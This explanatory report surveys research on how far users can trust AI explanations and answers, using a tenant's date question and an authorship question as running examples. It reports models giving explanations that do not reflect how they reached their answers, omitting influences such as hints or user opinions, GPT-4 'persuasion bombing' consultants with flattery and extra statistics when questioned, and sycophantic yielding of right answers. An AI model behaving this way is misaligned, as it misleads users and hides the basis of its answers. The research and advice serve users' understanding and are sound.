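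Medical questions show similar problems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three widely used commercial models and reports that their reasoning steps often did not drive their answers, and that they readily used hints without acknowledging them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each element of a question, such as a clinical test, affected the answer, and compared that with the effect the explanation implied. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50, which the paper calls moderately faithful, while the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. With so few questions, GPT-3.5's true score could plausibly lie between 0.18 and 0.77.

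Agolli draws a distinction that helps explain such gaps. Some information may shape a model's conclusions without being available to the process that assesses them. If the same is true of the process that writes its explanations, a model could give an incomplete account without anything like an intention to hide something.

### When unfaithfulness matters

An unfaithful argument can still be sound. The figures in the medical example are typical of textbook exercises, so a model might recall "about 15%" from its training data and only then write out the count of 1,000 people. The count would not have produced the answer, but it would still support it, because 9 divided by 58.5 is 15.4%. A faithful account can also describe a bad method, as "I treated 90 days as three months" may do. The man who has checked every figure and step doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer.

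Faithfulness does matter when he wants to predict how the AI will do on the next question. If it used the count to reach 15%, it will probably also get the right answer for a different illness rate. If it recalled the figure, it may give 15% again when the rate is 10% and the answer should be 67%. He can test this by changing the rate in a fresh conversation, which is more reliable than asking the AI which method it used.

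It also matters when an answer depends on weighing many considerations. Suppose the AI chooses the pamphlet's second writer because his name is more common in its training data, and then lists three similarities of style. All three may be real, but the list misleads the user if the AI left out five similarities to the first writer. Checking each item wouldn't reveal the omission, but asking for the case for the opposite answer might, because it gives the AI a reason to mention the similarities it left out.

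Finally, faithfulness matters when the user suspects that her opinion influenced the answer. The tenant might ask, "Did you say that because I said it?" and get a sincere-sounding no. Going by Young's figures, that denial would be weak evidence, because models often don't mention an opinion that changed their answer. She will learn more by asking again in a new conversation without giving her opinion.

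## Why a wrong explanation can convince

The user who asked about the pamphlet could check very few of the AI's reasons, but the reasons probably made her more confident in its answer. Researchers have measured this effect by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and recording which ones they accept. Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an answer, even when it is wrong.

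### How an explanation raises confidence

Checking an explanation takes effort, so people often judge it by what they notice at a glance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on these shortcuts. Readers may go by the text's fluency or by superficial cues to expertise, and some trust a system more simply because it explains itself. Psychologists have also found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations.

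These shortcuts are unreliable with a language model because it can write a fluent, detailed case for either of two rival answers, as it could for either author of the pamphlet.

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing. Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers without being asked because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer wordy replies. When people compare two replies they can't check, they can only reward the one that looks better.

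A good explanation also makes the reader feel she understands. Each statement leads to the next, nothing seems missing, and she feels she can stop asking. That feeling depends on how well the statements fit together, and they can fit together even when one is false. For example, "The test detects 90% of cases, so you have a 90% chance of being ill" seems clear, but the true figure in the earlier example was 15%.

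Kim and colleagues measured how an AI's explanations affect whether people want to ask more. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, only 28% did. For right answers, the share fell from 71% to 28%. Explanations reduced follow-up questions by a similar amount in both cases, although only the wrong answers needed more questioning.

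### What explanations did to people's answers

These figures come from an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Kim and colleagues preregistered it, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they weren't told which answers were right.

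The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and the last column gives the likelihood ratio of a participant being convinced.

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 0.9 |
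| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.9 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 1.1 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 1.0 |

All four ratios are close to 1, so a participant finding an answer convincing was almost no evidence that it was right. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each reply justified its answer. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues used unusually hard questions, choosing only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. This is probably why participants accepted wrong answers so often even without an explanation. Unlike the tenant, they also had no earlier answer of their own to defend. She might therefore be harder to convince, but that wouldn't make her better at telling a good explanation from a bad one.

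Most AIs are right more than half the time. If Theta had been right 79% of the time, its explanations would have helped people mainly by making them defer to it more often, which a user can do without reading any explanation. The explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about 5. If people had accepted the more accurate Theta's answers at the same rates, they would have been right on 58% of the questions without explanations and 65% with them, while someone who accepted every answer would have been right on 79%.

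Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, asking it whatever they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a right answer.

The researchers then asked participants to try the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, participants kept the same final answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer or given them more information. The group was too small to show how common this is, but these participants seem to have gained some false reassurance from the follow-up prompts.

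### Sources and visible contradictions

In the main experiment, links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% when the answer had no explanation, and from 83% to 77% when it had one. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, while Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search tools often gave inaccurate sources.

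Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link usually got the wrong answer. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. Part of that difference may be because careful people open more links.

Links can also reassure people who don't use them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible.

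Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of that gap.

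Noticing these contradictions takes one division or one comparison, yet seven in ten people still accepted the answer. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contradicted itself. Based on these very small numbers, a contradiction is a strong reason to doubt an answer, but a consistent explanation is only weak evidence that the answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of 12/9, or 1.3. It would raise the probability that the AI's answer to the tenant is right from 79% (odds of 27 to 7) to 84% (36 to 7).

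### Plain explanations and persuasive ones

An experiment with 320 people suggests that asking for a plainer explanation doesn't solve the problem of confident prose misleading people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a secondary-school student passed a course. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts, such as the student's study time and absences, and a prediction from GPT-4o. After each case, they learned whether their own choice was correct.

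One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions were right in about 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the style requested.

None of the explanations significantly affected how accurate people's decisions were. They did affect how often people followed the AI, but only the neutral explanations clearly raised that rate compared with predictions alone. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive, but the effect tapered off with the extreme style, perhaps because people did not find it convincing.

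Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions to find out why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not improve decisions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could to some extent tell when to trust it. People who also saw an explanation followed both right and wrong predictions more often than the first group did, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found.

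A neutral tone may therefore be more misleading than a sales pitch, which puts some readers on their guard. Marusich and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people given explanations tended to overestimate a model's accuracy. The tenant shouldn't trust an explanation more because it sounds balanced.

### When questions bring more persuasion

When a user questions an explanation they distrust, the AI may respond with more explanation of the same kind. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues observed this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that many of the consultants questioned the model's suggestions or asked it to justify them.

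GPT-4 first replied with more statistics and information to support its original conclusion. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of tactics, such as claiming credibility, reinforcing its logical arguments and trying to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested.

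Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh, who interviewed the researchers, reports 4,339 prompts and 72 consultants who tried to validate the outputs. Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* both give 244 consultants, and the latter also counts 132 attempts to validate an output. These figures would be consistent if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them made the 132 attempts, but the number of participants remains uncertain.

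The study has other limits. Stephen Downes points out that it used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If the choice of brand was a matter of judgement, the model may sometimes have been defending a reasonable recommendation. Walsh writes that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but a user would also need to know how it behaved when they were right to judge whether its persistence was a sign of either.

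Skills4Good AI claims that pushback led to escalation in all 132 attempts. If so, the escalation, including the extra statistics, didn't show whether GPT-4's answer was right or wrong. Newer models may respond differently, and some give in when a user challenges them.

The researchers advise users to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. Checking facts elsewhere is sound advice, but asking for neutral replies is doubtful, because in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues only neutral explanations clearly made people follow the AI more.

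### Persuasion by quantity

Newer models can be very persuasive when someone asks them to be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their topics, do research beforehand and win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

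The researchers attribute the advantage to how much information the AI can produce quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. This suggests that the AI's case seems strong to a user partly because the AI can write so much in a few seconds.

A larger study, published in the journal *Science*, also found that quantity persuades. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that the volume of information did more to convince the nearly 77,000 participants in Britain than personalisation or psychological tricks, even when not all of it was true. According to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column, models told to focus on facts and information made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. When researchers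 prompted GPT-4 to include a lot of information, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. At 62% accuracy, 9 or 10 of 25 claims would be false, compared with 5 or 6 at 78%.

Most people cannot check 25 claims in ten minutes, so each additional claim makes the case look stronger and makes it more likely that some claims go unchecked. Investor.bg compares this to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which a speaker makes more points than the opponent can answer in the time available.

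In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers the same finding good news. He argues that if models persuade by citing evidence and making arguments, they persuade as people do and have no magic words that bypass a reader's judgement. He is right that information should be able to change a person's mind, but a reader who can't check the information is responding to how much of it there is, and the *Science* results suggest that it can become less accurate as the amount increases.

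It is also unclear how far these studies apply outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts their results but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AIs' advantage over professionals probably doesn't carry over. Investor.bg mentions that the researchers had to pay people to take part, while a campaign might struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot for long. This matters less for the tenant, because she started the conversation herself and is reading the replies closely.

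A bigger difference is that nobody has told her AI to persuade her. The *Science* study and the June 2026 experiments tested models that were trying to change people's views, mostly on political issues. They show how convincing a model can be, but not how often an ordinary explanation of a wrong answer misleads someone. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to her situation, although it used an older model.

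### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations don't always increase misplaced trust. Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task at a public art festival. They also describe work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned technical summaries of an AI's predictions into short stories. The stories helped people understand much better how the AI had reasoned, but didn't change how often they agreed with it.

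A wrong explanation seems less likely to convince when it contains something the reader can compare with a fact she knows or can find out. In the Brazil example, the two population figures were enough to show that the answer was wrong. With the explanations of student grades, participants could confirm from the table that a student had missed two classes, but not that two absences made a pass likely. The disputed step was the weight GPT-4o gave to each fact, and participants had nothing to check it against.

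An outside check helped P2, a participant in Kim and colleagues' small ChatGPT study. The question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and its explanation convinced P2 at first. After opening the sources, P2 noticed the mistake and gave the right answer. The doubling may have looked orderly, but the assumed board size needed checking.

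The reader also has to know enough to recognise a clue. Kim and colleagues note that contradictions may have little effect when a reply is long and complex or when spotting them takes specialist knowledge. So the same explanation can help one reader find a mistake and convince another that there isn't one.

### Signs that an explanation is persuading you

No wording in an explanation reliably shows that it is false. But some signs suggest that your confidence has risen for a reason unrelated to the truth, and each of them calls for a particular check:

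- You feel surer but can't name a fact you have verified. Go back to the confidence you wrote down before the test, and change it only for things you have checked.
- You understand every sentence but can't use the method yourself. Change one number and work out the new answer without the AI.
- The reply got longer after you questioned it. Find the sentence that answers your objection, and leave the rest aside until you have checked that one.
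- The AI apologises or praises your question but keeps its conclusion. Ignore the courtesies and look for a new reason.
- The conclusion doesn't match the details. Redo any sums, and compare the figures with the first sentence.
- The reply has links, and they make you feel better before you have opened any. Open the one that supports the most important claim.

These checks are harder for the user with the pamphlet, because she can't verify the claims about punctuation and printing that matter most. She can still list the claims she can look up and check one at random. Suppose 90% of such claims are true when the AI's answer is right and 62% when it is wrong. (The 62% comes from the persuasion study and the 90% is invented.) If the claim she checks is true, the likelihood ratio is 90/62, and the chance that the answer is right rises from 79% to 85%. If the claim is false, the ratio is 10/38,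 and the chance falls to 50%.

If she checks three claims and all are true, the chance rises to 92%, assuming errors in them are independent. In practice she should expect a lower figure, because the facts that are easiest to look up, such as the pamphlet's date, are also the ones a model is most likely to get right, whoever the author was.

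## Challenging the answer and seeing whether it holds

A user who can't check the AI's reasons, like the one with the pamphlet, can still dispute its answer and see whether the AI keeps it. Keeping the answer is *holding*, and giving it up is *yielding*. Models hold some wrong answers and give up some right ones, and how often depends on the model and on what the user says.

### Three kinds of pushback

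| Kind | What the message contains | Example from the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare challenge | Doubt or disagreement, nothing else | "Are you sure?" or "I think that's wrong." |
| Rival answer | A different answer | "I think the last day is 28 February." |
| Counterargument | A different answer and a reason for it | "December has 31 days, January 31 and February 28. That makes 90, so the last day is 28 February." |

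A counterargument is the most useful of these to the tenant, because it gives the AI a specific claim to check. A good reply would also show her where her count went wrong.

She should note which kind of pushback she used. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared eleven models and found that their ranking when a user simply challenged the answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion.

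These kinds of challenge can overlap. If a question has only two possible answers, "You are wrong" already tells the AI which answer the user prefers. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the challenge in one widely used test is "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which combines a question with an opinion.

### Why models yield

The best-known explanation is that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants in 2023. As Saadat and Nemzer (2026) recount in *Certainty robustness*, people and the automated scorers used in training sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a right one. Training a model to please these judges made it lose some accuracy.

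Newer evidence suggests that this is only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to continue ordinary text. In instruction tuning, it imitates model answers to requests. Only after that does preference tuning push it towards the answers people like better. One of their tests disputed answers to mathematics and medical questions and measured how often the models gave up right answers:

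| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

Preference tuning made two of the three models firmer. Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice, which gave nine comparisons. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model's score before preference tuning was already at least 92% of its score afterward.

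The high figures after pre-training seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that models at this stage rarely drop an answer when a user objects. The type of pushback may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues used four levels of increasingly strong rebuttals, with justifications and citations added in the last two, and Yao and colleagues found that models defer to claims in the prompt even before any preference tuning. Models that have only been pre-trained also produce many malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

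Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy by identifying a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measuring how strongly each set of training data activated it. Instruction data and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. Human preferences may still be partly responsible, because larger models that had gone through preference tuning wrote much of the instruction data and may have passed on some of their sycophancy.

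Models also give in because they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that pushback overturned a model's uncertain answers more often than its certain ones, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. The difference was about 16 points for GPT-5.4 on business and economics questions, and 70 points for Llama 3.3 70B on the economics questions.

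When a model backs down under pushback, that can be evidence that its answer was wrong. Uncertain answers are wrong more often, so a model that backs down mainly when it is unsure will abandon more wrong answers than right ones. But asking again in fresh conversations may reveal the same uncertainty without any pressure. If the tenant's ten samples have already split 7-2-1, a later retreat under pushback partly repeats that evidence.

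An AI may also give way more easily when the user's claim is hard to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always stuck to well-established facts, whatever kind of pressure the user applied. On logic puzzles, they accepted a wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. So an AI that holds firm on the capital of France may still give way on a question about a lease with several interacting clauses.

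### Why models hold

A model can stick to its answer for reasons other than being right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then repeated the question with advice from a made-up second model and stated how accurate that model was. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The researchers showed the model its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

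Averaged over all the advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden from it and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, the figures were 85% and 39%. When the advice was blank and the answer was visible, it never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer made the model more confident, although this gave it no new information about the city.

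The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33% of the time, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. In an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed 75% of the planted wrong answers but only 9% of its own right ones, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

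The same models also gave opposing advice too much weight. When the first answer was hidden, such advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem calls for, while supporting advice had nearly the right effect. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.3/0.7) = 1.7

which still leaves it 63% likely to be right. In the experiment, Gemma usually switched in such cases unless its confidence was above about 96%. Even advice from a model that was right half the time, which on a two-answer question is worthless, usually changed its answer when its confidence was below 77%.

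GPT-4o and o1-preview also preferred their own visible answers. So when an AI stands by its answer in the same conversation, it does so partly because the first answer is still visible. A fresh conversation would better show the tenant what the AI would say without it.

### "Are you sure?"

The first well-known measurement of bare challenges was the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues in 2023. According to the summary in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), challenges such as "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks, and accuracy fell as a result.

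Later figures vary widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%. Saadat and Nemzer tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They challenged each first answer once with "Are you sure?" and, separately, once with "You are wrong!" The last four columns of the table show how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

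| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 | 93 (71%) | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 | 14 (8%) | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 | 30 (23%) | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 | 14 (19%) | 18 |

Claude nearly always kept its right answers when the user challenged them with a question, but changed most of them when the user flatly denied them. GPT-5.2 changed more than twice as many right answers after the question as after the denial. Gemini 3 Pro held up well against both. A user who knew only that these were strong models could not have predicted these differences. First-answer accuracy doesn't explain them either, since Claude and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate at first.

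The experiment didn't include a run in which the models just answered again, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway. But chance alone can hardly explain why Claude lost 9 of its 131 right answers under one wording and 93 of the same 131 under another.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared asking a model to reconsider its answers with simply challenging them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When asked to answer again and change only if it was sure it had been wrong, it lost 5 right answers and corrected none. When given a bare challenge, such as "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 and corrected 12. Tran compares the effect to added randomness, since the challenge makes the model more likely to change its answer without pointing it to a better one.

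### Naming a rival answer

Tran then separated the disagreement from the rival answer by giving the model an answer with or without a statement that its own was wrong. For the same 200 questions:

| Follow-up message | Of 119 right answers, lost | Of 81 wrong answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Disputes the model's answer and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
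| Disputes the model's answer and states the right one | 15 | 65 |

The stated answer accounted for most of the effect. The model took up a plainly stated answer about as often when that answer was wrong (65% of the time) as when it was right (70%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.92 for the AI's original answer. If the tenant's AI behaved this way, its switch to "late" after she said "I think it's late" would lower the chance that its original answer was right only from 79% to 78%.

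Disputing the model's answer as well made the result more informative. The model then accepted 25% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, a ratio of 0.31, which would lower the chance that its first answer was right to 55%. Phi-4, another open model, was even better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. It gave up 8 of its roughly 140 right answers for wrong ones, but accepted the right answer in 50 of the roughly 60 cases where it had started out wrong. With those rates, the chance would fall to 21%, and the tenant's answer would be much more likely than the model's.

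These estimates assume that she is right whenever the AI is wrong, as she must be when a question has only two possible answers. They also come from ordinary trivia questions. On questions that people dispute, the models might be worse at telling a good rival answer from a bad one.

Polite wording didn't change the general pattern. Across 27 everyday phrasings, messages that named the right answer corrected an average of 27.5% of all items, and messages that named no answer corrected 2.6%. "I think it's", followed by the right answer, worked nearly as well as a blunt correction, while "I think you might be off" had little effect.

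Some errors were hard to correct without stating the right answer, which is discouraging for someone who doesn't know it. Tran examined the 81 answers that remained wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests had corrected two of them by the fifth turn, and a fresh chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Larger follow-up tests on four models of up to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

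Letting the model decline to answer may tell the user more. When Tran told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the wrong answers that had survived and 62% of the right ones. So it still answered in 38% of the right cases and 6% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 6. At those rates, the tenant's 79% would rise to 96% if the AI answered and fall to 72% if it abstained. The 6% represents only about five answers from one small model, so the result is promising enough to follow up but not to rely on.

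### Giving an argument

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of arguments without the social pressure of a disagreeing user. They had models write short arguments for wrong answers to exam questions. After a model answered one of these questions correctly in a new session, they showed it the argument for the wrong answer, with the remark that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct". The table gives the share of correct answers that the models then abandoned.

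| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 18% |

The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so an assistant that works through a problem before replying may do better. Making the argument longer had almost no effect on average. Ten-sentence arguments worked better than one-sentence arguments against the two smaller Qwen models. The firmest models gave way slightly less often to the longer arguments, but that difference could be due to chance.

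Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session increased the share of abandoned answers by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 19 for Qwen3.5 4B. This is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model favours what it takes to be its own work. If the tenant has persuaded the AI in one chat, pasting its concession into another as "what you said yesterday" puts more pressure on the AI without giving it any new evidence.

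The models' willingness to abandon right answers also varied by subject, averaging 21% in elementary mathematics, 75% in professional law and 81% in questions about moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can verify answers in mathematics, while in law or ethics it is easier to make a plausible case for several answers. The tenant's question involves both mathematics and law, so it should be hard to persuade the AI to change its answer on the number of days in December, but easier on whether a clause counts the day of signing.

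*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* finds that the task explains far more of the variation in yielding than the model family does. Nikeghbal and colleagues found the reverse, with the challenged model accounting for 77% of the variation and the subject for 9%. This is probably partly because they tested very different models, from a small Llama that nearly always gave way to models that usually held their answers. Both factors give users reason not to assume that a yielding rate measured for one model or subject applies to another.

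GPT-5.1 was among the models least likely to change their answers when challenged, but it was also the best at getting other models to change theirs. It wrote 24% of the arguments the researchers picked as most effective for each question, more than any other model. If the tenant asks a strong AI to write her counterargument, she may therefore get one that overturns a right answer. It is safer to send the step she relied on, because the reply will then address her own possible mistake.

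Another way to argue with an AI is to quote a source. After four models had repeated a wrong answer, Tran gave them a sentence found by a search program. The best-ranked sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best-ranked one that didn't contain it corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70% of right answers. So pasting in a loosely related passage may do more harm than saying nothing.

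### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers. To interpret a change of answer, a user also needs to know how often pushback makes a model abandon a wrong one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured this for both right and wrong answers, using four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, read the opinions of six invented peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again.

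In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models lost 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models lost 62.9% of their right answers, 47 percentage points more than in the comparison condition. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, an increase of only 19 points.

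The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Half the peers in the mixed group were already giving the right answer, so models that had been wrong had help before the other three joined in. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the increases are. Qu and colleagues add that the questions the models got wrong were probably harder, and that a correct answer without an explanation may not help a model solve a problem it has already failed.

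The models differed widely here too. When its peers unanimously disagreed with it, Qwen2.5-7B changed nearly all of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B held to its answers more firmly, including its mistakes. It gave up 18% of its right answers and corrected only 5% of its wrong ones.

Asking models to think harder made them keep more of their right answers but correct fewer of their wrong ones. When their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 64% of their right answers. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 37%, and asking them to reflect on the whole conversation before settling on an answer reduced it to 41%. But reflection also lowered the correction rate when the peers were unanimously right, from 53% to 33%, as the models mostly went back to their first answers, right or wrong. If the tenant writes "think carefully before you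 change your mind", the AI may become firmer, but it won't necessarily get better at telling her good objections from her bad ones.

### What holding and yielding are worth

Suppose the tenant's AI holds 90% of its right answers under pushback and 75% of its wrong ones (invented rates). Of the 34 disagreements per hundred questions, the AI was right in 27 and wrong in 7:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Chance that its original answer is right |
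|---|---|---|---|
| AI holds | 24.3 | 5.25 | 82% |
| AI yields | 2.7 | 1.75 | 61% |

If the AI holds to its answer, the likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the chance that the answer is right only from 79% to 82%. If it yields, the ratio is 10/25, or 0.4. That is stronger evidence, but the original answer is still more likely to be right than the tenant's, even if the AI has apologised for it.

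If she accepts the AI's original answer every time, she is right on 90 of the 100 questions. If she returns to her own answer whenever the AI yields, she gains the 1.75 cases in which the AI's original answer was wrong but loses the 2.7 in which it was right. She is then right on 89.05 questions, slightly fewer than if she had never pushed back.

She could do better by checking a calendar whenever the AI backs down, which would settle all 4.45 of those cases. If she resolves them correctly and otherwise follows the AI, she is right on 91.75 questions.

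If you keep pushing until the AI gives way, its giving way is weaker evidence that the original answer was wrong. If each challenge independently makes the AI abandon 10% of its remaining right answers and 25% of its remaining wrong ones, five challenges make it abandon 41% and 76%. The ratio between the two is then 0.54, compared with 0.4 for a single challenge, and the chance that the original answer was right falls only to 67%. If the AI holds all five times, the same calculation raises that chance to 91%. This is probably too high, because each repetition adds another copy of the answer to the conversation, which may make the AI more likely to repeat it again whether or not it is right.

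An AI that is harder to sway may stick to its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones, so challenging it isn't necessarily a better test. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model to resist unsupported pushback can make it worse at correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence.

### Counting every change from a wrong answer

To calculate the ratio for yielding, you need the share of wrong answers that the model gives up, including those it replaces with another wrong answer. Many published figures count only the wrong answers that became right. If you use those, you may misjudge whether yielding is evidence for or against the original answer.

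In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers (54%) after being asked "Are you sure?" and corrected 6 of its 67 wrong ones (9%). If those 6 were the only wrong answers it changed, it was 6 times as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and a change would be strong evidence that the original answer was right. But nobody counted how many of the other 61 wrong answers changed to different wrong answers. If all of them did, the ratio would be 0.54, and a change would be evidence against the original answer. The data therefore don't show whether a user should trust GPT-5.2's original answer more or less after it changes its answer.

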